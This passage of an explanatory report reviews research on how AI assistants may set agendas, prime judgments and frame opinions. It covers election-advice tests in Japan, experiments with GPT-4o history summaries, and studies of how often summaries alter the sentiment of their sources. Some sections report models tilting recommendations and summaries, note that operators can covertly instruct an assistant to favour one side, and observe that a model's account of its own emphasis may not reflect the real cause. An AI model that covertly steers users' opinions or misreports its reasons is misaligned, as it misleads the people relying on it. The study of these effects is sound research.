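An assistant's independent influence on the agenda depends on how much its choice of topics differs from that of news outlets, and on whether those outlets then follow its choices.

Suppose assistants give crime the same share of attention as the news does, plus a constant extra $s$ percentage points. Outlets take a fraction $k$ of their priorities from assistants and the rest from everything else, which on its own would give crime a share $E$. If crime's share of the news settles at $n$, then:

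$$n = (1-k)E + k(n+s), \quad\text{so}\quad n - E = \frac{ks}{1-k}$$

With an extra 2 points from assistants, crime's share of the news rises by about 0.2 points if $k$ is 0.1, by 2 points if it is 0.5 and by 18 points if it is 0.9. A small tilt is therefore almost harmless while outlets rely little on assistants, but it could become very large if outlets took most of their priorities from them. The model is crude because it treats all outlets alike and assumes that events never counteract the tilt.

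Comparisons such as Geiß's give some idea of $s$, but there is no good estimate of $k$. The closest evidence is an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, cited by Suzgun and colleagues, which found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles, mostly at smaller local outlets. This is weak evidence about priorities, because a reporter can use AI to write up a council meeting without asking it which meeting to cover. Assistants would influence priorities more directly when journalists ask them for story ideas or background.

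Outlets could also change what they cover to win citations, but the reward is small now. Carragher cites an estimate that users click about one AI citation in twenty. The incentive would grow if readers came to depend on assistants to find news. Carragher calculates that if all Google search traffic went through AI Overviews, and readers followed its citations, the concentration of American news by owner would rise by 33.3%. Combining the outlets of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery raises it by 9.9%. The first figure is hypothetical, since nobody has yet shown that traffic follows citations like this.

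The loop might instead be financial. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI answers take away the traffic that pays for publishing, the best publishers block crawlers first, and the material left for assistants gets worse. Separate evidence supports parts of this process. The paper cites an estimate that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and blocking is more common among the most popular websites. But Yang's citation data do not yet show the decline in sources that the model predicts.

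Researchers could estimate $k$ with an experiment like the one King and colleagues ran with news outlets. The researchers would randomly vary the story ideas that an assistant suggests to newsrooms already using one. They would then count how many of the suggested issues appear in print and check whether rival outlets cover them the following week.

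## Can emphasis change the standards by which people judge leaders and policies?

Emphasis in the news can probably change how people judge a leader, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that news affects which issues people consider important. This effect, called priming, is hard to demonstrate because other processes produce the same pattern in a survey. An AI assistant also selects criteria when a user asks how a leader has done, but no study seems to have tested whether users then judge the leader by those criteria.

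### Altered newscasts in New Haven

Iyengar and colleagues gave media priming its name in their 1982 paper, which reports two experiments in New Haven, Connecticut. In November 1980 and February 1981, they paid residents $20 each to watch the evening news at Yale University for four days. The researchers had cut some stories and inserted others that ABC or NBC had shown earlier, but participants believed they were seeing recordings of the previous evening's broadcast. Participants filled in a questionnaire the day before the first broadcast and another the day after the last. The researchers told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes, and nobody expressed doubt about this afterwards.

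In the first experiment, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in America's defences, and 15 saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before seeing the stories and second, behind inflation, afterwards. The other group's ranking of defence stayed roughly the same.

The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15 people. Each group saw repeated stories on one issue (defence, pollution or inflation) and none on the other two. Pollution rose from fifth to second in importance among people who saw the pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw the defence stories. The inflation stories had no effect on how important people thought inflation was, probably because they had already rated it an average of 18.5 on a scale that ended at 20.

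### How viewers judged Carter

Participants also rated Jimmy Carter's performance as president, both overall and on each problem. If stories about defence lead people to judge Carter by defence, these two ratings should match more closely among people who saw the stories. Iyengar and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each group, after allowing for party loyalty:

| Issue | Coverage stressed it | Coverage left it out |
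|---|---|---|
| Defence (first experiment) | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Defence (second experiment) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution (second experiment) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation (second experiment) | 0.63 | 0.39 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but the groups were very small. With 13 people, a correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.87. By the usual test for comparing two correlations, only the gap between 0.88 and 0.53 is hard to explain by chance. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of five to ten viewers to the same newscast, so one talkative person could have influenced everyone in the room.

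The results for Carter's personal qualities were less consistent. The researchers expected a weaker effect on judgments of his competence and hardly any on judgments of his integrity. In the first experiment, the effect on competence was the opposite of what they predicted. The correlation between ratings of Carter on defence and ratings of his competence was 0.03 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.58 among those who did not. In the second experiment, the effect of the pollution stories on competence was also slightly in the opposite direction. Carter had lost the election before the first experiment and left office before the second, so participants were looking back on a president whose record was complete.

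Kobayashi, Miura and Inamasu (2017), in *Media Priming Effect*, repeated a follow-up experiment that Iyengar's team had published in 1984 and found no statistically significant priming. They registered their plan in advance, showed Japanese undergraduates news about moving American military bases in Okinawa, and measured how the students judged the prime minister. Since they changed the country, the issue and the kind of participant, the original result could still be right for American viewers in the 1980s. But since the effect didn't appear after these changes, we can't assume that AI assistants produce it, because they differ from television news much more.

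### Automatic recall or a judgment about importance

Iyengar and colleagues explained priming by accessibility, or how easily a concept comes to mind. They drew on the theory of spreading activation, in which thinking about one concept makes linked concepts easier to recall. On this account, viewers could start judging Carter on defence without agreeing with the stories or deciding that defence mattered.

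Some of their other results suggest that viewers were less passive than this. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people to write down their reactions to the stories they remembered. Those who wrote more objections raised their rating of the problem's importance less, with a correlation of −0.40. One viewer called a story on toxic waste overdone because the reporter had admitted having no evidence of a link with lung disease. People who knew more about politics objected more. These results concern agenda-setting, and the researchers did not report the same test for priming. But they mentioned later experiments in which priming was stronger when the news presented the president as responsible for the problem, so relevance seems to matter as well as ease of recall.

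Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick challenged the accessibility explanation in 2000. Wikisum's *Miller and Krosnick*, a set of student notes on their paper, outlines the experiment. All participants watched the same basic news, some with added stories about drugs, immigration or crime, and then rated President Clinton overall and on the issue. Miller and Krosnick found priming but concluded that it came from people judging the issue to be more important, and that this depended on people's trust in the media and their political knowledge.

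Miller and Krosnick write in their paper's subtitle that "politically knowledgeable citizens are guided by a trusted source". This seems to conflict with the New Haven result, where knowledge helped people resist. Both could be true if knowledge helps people argue with a source they distrust and learn from one they trust. The results for the inflation group in New Haven are harder to reconcile with Miller and Krosnick's account. Those viewers did not come to think inflation more important, yet their ratings of Carter on inflation and overall were more closely related than other viewers' were. This is only weak evidence because the group had just 15 people.

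If priming works by making an issue more accessible in memory, an assistant's answer could affect even a user who distrusts the assistant. If it works by leading people to judge the issue important, the effect should depend on whether the user thinks the assistant is a good guide to what matters.

### Learning that looks like priming

Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, argued that much of the evidence for priming instead shows people adopting the positions of politicians or parties they already prefer. When an issue gets more attention, some people learn for the first time where the politicians stand on it, and they often then change their own position to match. Their opinion on the issue now matches their opinion of the politician, which is also what priming would produce.

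Suppose a mayor supports street cameras, and a pollster interviews eight residents before and after weeks of coverage of the plan. The table gives the number of residents in each position before and after:

| | For cameras | Against cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the mayor | 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| Disapprove of the mayor | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 |

Because the residents split evenly on both questions, the correlation is the number whose two opinions match (for both the cameras and the mayor, or against both) minus the number whose opinions don't match, all divided by eight. This is (4 − 4) / 8 = 0 before the coverage and (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5 afterwards.

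Priming could cause this change. A resident who liked the mayor but opposed cameras starts to judge the mayor by the cameras and withdraws approval. Another, who disliked the mayor but wanted cameras, starts to approve of the mayor.

Learning could cause the same change. The first resident learns that the mayor supports the cameras and decides they are a good idea. The second learns that the mayor's rival opposes the cameras and turns against them.

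A pollster who interviewed people only after the coverage could not tell whether priming or learning had occurred. Lenz therefore used panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once. In the example, this means correlating residents' opinions of the cameras in the first interview with their opinions of the mayor in the second. The correlation is 0.5 if priming occurred, because their views on cameras never changed, and 0 if learning occurred, because their views of the mayor never changed.

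Lenz reanalysed four cases that other researchers had attributed to priming and found little evidence of it in any of them. Weeks of camera stories could make a mayor with an unpopular plan lose an election if they prime voters, but if voters learn from them instead, the stories don't hurt the mayor and may even win supporters over to the plan.

### Replies to Lenz

Matthews (2017), in *Issue Priming Revisited*, objected that Lenz's analyses had largely left out the people most open to priming, those who in at least one interview reported neither voting for a major party nor intending to. When Matthews included them, he found clear evidence of priming in data from six national elections. This makes sense, since people need a preferred party before they can adopt its position. It also suggests that both researchers could be right, with committed voters following their party and uncommitted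 voters using the issue to choose one.

People acquire some attitudes early and hold them firmly, such as party loyalty, religious belief and feelings about social groups. Most people's opinions about particular policies are much weaker. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argued that attention to a subject tends to prime the firm attitudes and change the weak ones, and found support for this in earlier research and five new cases. On this account, coverage of street cameras would more often change what residents think of cameras than what they think of the mayor. But if the coverage connected the cameras with a minority group, it could lead people to judge the mayor by their feelings about that group.

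Lenz's argument is also mainly about policy positions, whereas participants in the New Haven experiments judged Carter's performance on defence. In his later book, *Follow the Leader?*, Lenz accepts that voters judge politicians by their performance and finds that policy positions matter much less.

Results based on performance ratings have their own alternative explanation, called projection. Someone who likes the mayor and reads about burglaries may decide that the mayor must be handling crime well. This also raises the correlation between the crime rating and the overall rating, but here the overall rating influences the crime rating. Hart and Middleton (2014) pointed out in *Priming Under Fire* that the usual studies cannot rule out projection. They tested both explanations together in a survey experiment and found evidence of priming but not of projection.

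Together, these studies make it likely that news can prime how people judge a leader's performance, especially among people without a settled party choice. The evidence that it primes opinions about specific policies is weaker.

### The criteria in an assistant's answer

If a resident asks an assistant how the mayor has done, without saying what counts as doing well, the assistant has to decide. It might compare burglary figures from before and after the election, then mention late buses in a final sentence. It could as easily have begun with the buses or the town's debts.

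The New Haven viewers saw stories about defence on one day and judged Carter on another, and they had to make the connection themselves. The assistant instead supplies the criteria when the user wants a judgment, along with the mayor's record on each. That should make the criteria easier to adopt, but also easier to notice and reject. A change in the user's opinion could also come from learning new facts rather than from giving old ones more weight, so the problem Lenz raised applies to assistants too.

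Users can also set the criterion, for example by asking how the mayor has done on buses. Most of the evidence about assistants comes from questions that name a criterion.

### Party recommendations in Japan's 2026 election

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, studied a more direct request, for voting advice. During the last week of Japan's general election campaign in February 2026, they put 36,300 questions to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two of the five were the same version of xAI's Grok with different search settings. Each question described an invented voter and asked which of 11 parties that voter should choose.

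The researchers varied the voter's gender and region, and whether the voter lived in a city. In 24 of the 25 versions, the voter also named their most important policy and gave an opinion on it. The researchers used every combination equally, so they could estimate the effect of each detail separately.

Policy opinions had by far the largest effects. On the issues that mattered most, they changed the probability that a model recommended a particular party by 50 to 98 percentage points. Gender was the strongest demographic factor. Models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to women 0.5 to 7 points less often than to men.

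All five models often sent voters with left-leaning opinions to the Japanese Communist Party, but how often depended on the issue. The table gives the range across the five models, compared with voters who stated no opinion:

| Voter's stated opinion | Change in Communist recommendations (points) |
|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 to +100 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +37 to +98 |
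| Replace nuclear power with renewables | +28 to +91 |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | +9 to +48 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | −7 to +6 |
| Accept more foreign workers | −7 to +6 |

The voters had said what mattered most to them, and a good adviser would use that, so large policy effects are not a fault in themselves. The model's own criteria affect its answer when several parties fit the voter's views. On every issue where the Communists took a left-leaning position, at least one other party, most consistently the Social Democrats, took the same one, so something other than the voter's stated opinion must have favoured the Communists.

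GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended the Communists much more often to voters who wanted cooperative relations with China (by 60 and 42 points, respectively). But in a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communists had neither supported nor opposed closer ties with China, while two other parties had supported them. The models may have inferred a whole political outlook from one opinion, and they seem to have matched voters with the party's general image rather than its position on China.

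The reasons a voter gave may have mattered too. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP 72 points more often when the voter wanted more foreign workers and argued that companies were going bankrupt for lack of staff. It recommended the Communists 77 points more often when the voter wanted easier permanent residency for foreigners and argued that harsh treatment was discrimination. These are different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. But it suggests that two opinions the researchers classed as left-leaning on immigration could lead to opposite recommendations.

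Only the version without a policy opinion left the criteria entirely to the model. GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party in 55% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 66%. The other models recommended the LDP in 41% to 50%. The researchers recorded which party each model chose and which sources it cited but did not analyse the reasons it gave, so the results don't show which criteria the models used when voters supplied none.

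### Did the available sources cause the pattern?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communist recommendations to the sources that models can reach. The party's website is open to AI companies' crawlers and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks similar to an ordinary news site. Major Japanese newspapers restrict crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited, and in a separate test the models sometimes classified parties' own pages as news. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center, goes further, saying that access to sources drives the results.

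The study's data make this doubtful as a full explanation. Party websites were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, but both versions of Grok relied mostly on national newspapers. Yet Grok had some of the largest Communist effects, including the 98-point effect for the constitution. Letting Grok search X as well as the web also made little difference, changing no party's share of its recommendations by more than two points.

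The researchers also repeated the experiment after the election with web search turned off. The preference for the Communists weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed about the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. It also appeared in four stronger models that they tested in March 2026:

| Effect of left-leaning opinions on Communist recommendations (points) | With search | Without search |
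|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +56 | +60 |
| Grok 4.20 | +46 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +43 | +42 |

The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of 100 questions without search, so it gives no useful comparison. The figures for the other three are uncertain because each model answered only four questions without a policy opinion in each condition. Even so, the pattern clearly does not require live access to the party's website. An open website could also have influenced the models through their training data, but the study did not test that.

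Better sources would solve only part of the problem. APARC recommends that election commissions publish party positions in machine-readable form, which might have stopped the models from treating the Communists as the party of closer ties with China. But an assistant would still need a way to choose between three parties with the same position, and to decide what to compare when a voter names no issue. Hall treats deciding how an assistant should turn a voter's values into advice as a separate problem from the quality of sources.

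### Do users adopt an assistant's criteria?

An assistant that judges the mayor by crime has applied a criterion, but it has primed the resident only if the resident then gives crime more weight. Miyazaki and Hall used invented voters, so their study examines the criteria that models apply and cannot show whether real voters adopted those criteria or followed the models' advice.

They do cite an experiment with real people, in which Yamil Velez and two colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots giving voting advice informed young voters without a party but seldom swayed them. Being swayed is different from being primed, though. A resident could start judging the mayor mainly by crime and still vote for the mayor if the crime record is good enough, so an experiment that measured only votes would not detect the change.

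Researchers could test priming by an assistant fairly directly. They would first ask people to rate the mayor on crime and on buses. They would then randomly give them one of two answers containing the same facts, one that dwells on crime and one that dwells on buses, and ask for an overall rating a day or more later. The analysis would fit this equation:

$$R = a + bC + dG + pCG + e$$

Here $R$ is the later overall rating, $C$ is the earlier rating on crime, $G$ is 1 for people who got the crime answer and 0 for the others, and $e$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. If $p$ is above zero, the crime rating counts for more among people who read the crime answer, which is priming. Because $C$ was measured before the answer, the answer cannot have changed it, which rules out both Lenz's alternative and projection. Using the same facts in both answers minimizes differences in what people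 learn.

The experiment would need far more people than took part in New Haven. If emphasis raised the correlation between the crime rating and the overall rating from 0.4 to 0.5, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

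## How do wording and emphasis in an answer change opinions?

Two logically equivalent descriptions of the same choice can lead people to opposite decisions. Stressing some considerations over others can also change opinions. Researchers call both framing, but they work differently. The answers of AI assistants differ from one another mostly in emphasis. In the main experiment on this so far, accurate AI summaries shifted readers' opinions slightly.

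### The disease problem

The standard example of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

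| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: **72% chose this** | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, two-in-three chance of saving nobody: **28%** |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: **22% chose this** | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, two-in-three chance that all 600 do: **78%** |

Both groups had the same options, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that the other 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

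Theories of rational choice require that a preference not depend on how someone describes the options. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call this requirement invariance. They use prospect theory to explain why people violate it. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point where everyone dies, and "die" suggests one where everyone lives. Each additional life gained or lost also counts for a little less than the one before.

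Suppose the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives, and a loss is the same with a minus sign. Saving 200 people is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. In the other version, losing 400 people is worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth two thirds of −24.5, or about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. The square root is only an example, and any curve that flattens in both directions gives the same pattern. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people also give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss worse.

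An assistant has to choose how to describe a risk whenever it reports one. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it was effective in half of cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally likely strains.

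### A Klan rally on the local news

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports two experiments on emphasis framing. In the first, people saw one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. The second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

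They also tested whether the stories worked through accessibility or importance. The stories changed how important people considered public order, but not how accessible either concept was. In the weighted sum that describes an attitude, this corresponds to a change in the weight of public order.

These results suggest that a frame can influence people who are already thinking of the consideration it emphasizes, which would not happen if frames worked only as reminders. But most Americans probably think of both free speech and disorder as soon as they hear of a Klan rally, so a reminder would have little effect. On an unfamiliar subject, an assistant's answer could well work by introducing considerations that the user had never thought of.

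### Does emphasis count as framing?

In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that researchers should drop the general term "framing" and concentrate on the equivalence kind. Their main argument is that two groups who read stories with different emphases have received different information. If their opinions then differ, one story may simply have contained better arguments, which is ordinary persuasion. But in the disease problem both groups got the same information, so only its presentation can explain the result.

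Cacciatore and colleagues blame framing's overlap with agenda-setting and priming on loose definitions. Many researchers define framing as making some aspect of an issue more salient, so almost any difference between two texts counts as a frame. Cacciatore and colleagues think this has made framing look more common and more powerful than it is.

The Klan experiment answers part of this criticism. If emphasis framing were just priming, and priming works by making things accessible, the stories should have changed how accessible the two concepts were, but they did not. The objection about persuasion is harder to answer. A story about disruption necessarily gives information about it, and viewers may have learned that the rally was more dangerous than they had thought. They would then have a good reason to consider public order more important.

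The usual reply is that political choices rarely have equivalent descriptions. "Protection against burglars" and "surveillance of residents" both describe street cameras, but neither description implies the other. Equivalent wordings exist mainly for numbers, and an argument about cameras is only partly about numbers. Cacciatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers turned to emphasis partly because they doubted whether equivalence experiments reflected everyday life. A field that studied only equivalence would have little to offer on most political news. It would also exclude episodic framing, which presents a problem through particular people, and thematic framing, which presents it through general conditions.

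Cacciatore and colleagues suggest extending equivalence framing to pictures. They cite an experiment in which researchers blended each viewer's facial features into photographs of hypothetical candidates. Viewers did not notice the blending, but they liked those candidates more. But an altered face hardly carries the same information as the original, so the example also shows how hard it is to find pure cases of equivalence framing outside numerical problems.

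Both sides can accept separate names for equivalence framing and emphasis framing. The 50-point difference in the disease problem came from equivalence framing, so it is weak evidence of how much an assistant could change someone's view of cameras by mentioning privacy first, which is emphasis framing.

### The two kinds of framing in an assistant's answer

Suppose the town has 100 burglaries a year, and the best estimate is that street cameras would prevent 20 of them. A resident asks an assistant whether the town should install them. Each row of the table gives two answers that the assistant could truthfully write:

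| | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | Cameras would probably prevent 20 of the town's 100 burglaries a year. | With cameras, the town would probably still have 80 of its 100 burglaries a year. |
| Emphasis framing | Cameras would probably prevent 20 of the town's 100 burglaries a year, and police could use the recordings in court. Some residents worry about privacy. | Cameras would probably prevent 20 of the town's 100 burglaries a year. They would also film everyone who walks through the centre, and the council has not decided who may watch the recordings. |

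In the first row, a reader can work out either answer from the other by subtraction. In the second row, both answers include the burglary estimate, but one also mentions evidence for the courts, while the other instead mentions that nobody has decided who may watch the recordings.

Real answers mostly differ in the second way, because two answers of several sentences seldom contain exactly the same information. There are 15,504 ways to choose five points out of 20, so two answers with randomly chosen points would almost never match. Models include some points more often than others, so real answers overlap much more than this, but even two answers with the same five points can order them differently or give them different amounts of space.

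Equivalence framing is also easier to fix than emphasis framing. With a few extra words, an assistant can give both sides of the figure, writing that cameras would prevent 20 burglaries but not the other 80. Emphasis framing has no comparable fix, because some point has to come first and most points have to be left out.

### Accurate histories from GPT-4o

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether accurate AI summaries can change opinions through their framing. They recruited 1,912 people who resembled the US population on several characteristics. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front, which campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures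 of students of colour.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of summary. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote three of them, and the fourth came from Wikipedia. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions to write from, based on survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

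After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events:

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
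|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. A shift of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving by a single point while the rest stay put. Assuming that opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time.

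The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write as a conservative may have conflicted with the model's leanings and made the text less effective. People may also resist messages that go against their politics, but that would not explain why conservatives responded to the liberal summaries.

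The default summaries are the most relevant to ordinary use, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Their effect was statistically significant across all readers but not within the separate groups of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in any of these groups. The effect may have been too small to detect in the smaller groups. Or, by chance, the people who read the default summaries may have been slightly more liberal to begin with, which would inflate the overall comparison but not the comparisons within each group.

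In the experiment, two accurate sources left readers with different opinions. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either, so the difference could mean that GPT-4o leaned left, that Wikipedia leaned right, or some of both. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, even without the instruction to act as a historian. The liberal and conservative summaries can be compared without a neutral standard because the same model wrote both. Their readers' opinions differed by about 0.3 points.

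### What one reading can show

The researchers deliberately picked events that few people know about. Daniel Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because many people already have firm opinions about them. He had thought that even the obscure events might well produce no effect. The result therefore applies best to subjects that users know little about, which are also subjects they are likely to ask an assistant about.

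Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether repeated use would produce a larger one. Karell told Dolan that small effects might accumulate but that this needs more research.

How much they accumulate depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose someone reads one such summary a week, each moves their opinion by 0.1 points, and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. The total shift just after each reading then approaches:

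$$\frac{0.1}{1-r}$$

If half of the effect remains after each week, the total levels off at 0.2 points. If 90% remains, it levels off at 1 point, a large change on a five-point scale. This assumes that every summary pushes the same opinion in the same direction and that the tenth has as much effect as the first. Both assumptions are generous, because a person's questions cover many subjects and people's opinions tend to become firmer as they learn more. An experiment that measured opinions repeatedly over several months could estimate $r$, the share that remains each week.

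The experiment also left out most of what distinguishes an assistant from an encyclopedia. Participants did not choose the subject, ask follow-up questions or have any history with the assistant. A conversation could strengthen the effect if the assistant returned to the same considerations, or weaken it if the user asked for the other side.

### How often summaries change the tone of their source

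People also ask assistants to summarize texts. Researchers can compare a summary with its source, which partly avoids having to decide what a neutral answer would look like. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models' summaries changed the framing of their source in 26.42% of cases. Framing here means sentiment. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted the pairs with different labels.

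The models tested in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* included GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. These are old or small by current standards, so the rate for current assistants could be quite different.

An earlier version of the study, by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, covered four models and shows which way the labels moved. The researchers used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Adding up the shifts in each direction gives:

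| | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

For most of these models, shifts in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so they would not amount to steering. The clear exception is Phi-3-mini's review summaries, which often turned a positive review into a neutral one. Most changes in the table were to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in less than 1% of the interview summaries and 1.6% to 4.0% of the review summaries.

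Even an unbiased error can mislead the person who reads that summary. But some of the apparent changes may come from mistakes by the labelling model rather than errors in the summaries. If the model mislabelled 5% of texts at random, nearly 10% of pairs would appear to change even if none had.

One of the study's examples is debatable. A customer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and returns it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary covers the good points in one clause, lists the faults and mentions the return. The review was labelled neutral and the summary negative. The summary gave the praise less space, but the customer also wrote that they were disappointed, so a negative summary seems to reflect their verdict fairly.

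Sentiment is also a crude measure of framing because it doesn't capture which considerations a text stresses. A summary of a council debate on cameras could leave out privacy but stay neutral in tone, and the study's method would count no change.

The researchers measured one kind of emphasis directly. In the published version, 10.12% of the models' outputs favoured material from early in the source. Such an output would make a review that opens with praise and ends with complaints seem more positive than it is, and might favour whoever spoke first in a council debate.

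To test whether changes in tone affect people, the researchers had 70 participants read either original reviews or model summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The published abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% more. The researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. The result shows that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a typical summary.

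Telling Llama-3-8B to be unbiased and not alter the sentiment hardly helped. The rate at which it altered sentiment rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on product reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on news interviews. Correcting one kind of emphasis can also make another worse. Making negative words less likely as the model wrote reduced the rate for reviews to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

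### Is emphasis manipulation or information?

A reader who changes their mind because an answer uses "saved" instead of "die" has learned nothing new, so the effect can't be defended as informing the reader. An assistant can cause this effect without intending to manipulate anyone.

Emphasis is different because the considerations it raises are often good reasons to change one's mind. If a resident supports cameras until an assistant points out that nobody has decided who may watch the recordings, the resident has learned something relevant. The same may be true of people who thought differently about strikes after first reading about the Seattle General Strike. Leaving out relevant facts to keep their opinions the same would not have made them better informed.

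This defence works best when the user did not know the fact or had forgotten it. It is less convincing for the Klan experiment, where the stories changed how much weight people gave to public order without making public order easier to recall. Readers can still learn what matters from a story if its writer had good grounds for stressing one side. People rely on doctors and lawyers in this way. A patient assumes that the risk a doctor mentions first and discusses longest is the one to worry about.

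Users probably assume that the points an assistant puts first or discusses at most length are the most important. But the order and length may instead reflect which arguments were common in the training data, or which ones earlier users rated highly. An answer could then mislead a user about what matters even though every sentence in it is true and relevant.

One way to judge an emphasis is to ask whether people would keep their opinion after reading everything relevant. Suppose residents who read only the answer about burglary support the cameras, those who read only the answer about recordings oppose them, and those who read a full account mildly support them. The burglary answer then left people closer to an informed opinion, even though it was one-sided. Shu and colleagues could have used a full account in place of Wikipedia, to see which summaries moved readers toward the opinions of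 people who had read it. Someone would still have to decide what belongs in the full account, a difficulty researchers also face when they look for omissions.

Whether an answer counts as manipulation also depends on intention. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o's history summaries liberal, so "manipulation" seems the wrong word for the default summaries, even if they steered readers. The word fits better when an operator instructs an assistant to favour one side and does not tell its users. Shu and colleagues found this easy to do. Summaries written under their liberal instructions had roughly twice the effect of the default ones and remained accurate.

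Readers may also find the slant hard to discover. Karell, quoted in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), contrasts the opaque development of chatbots with Wikipedia's openness about editing. Anyone who thinks a Wikipedia article gives the strikers too much space can look up who wrote the passage and argue for a change. A GPT-4o user can ask the model why it stressed the strikers' demands, but the model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the summary, and the explanation may not give the real cause.

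## Do individual stories and general explanations lead people to blame different causes?

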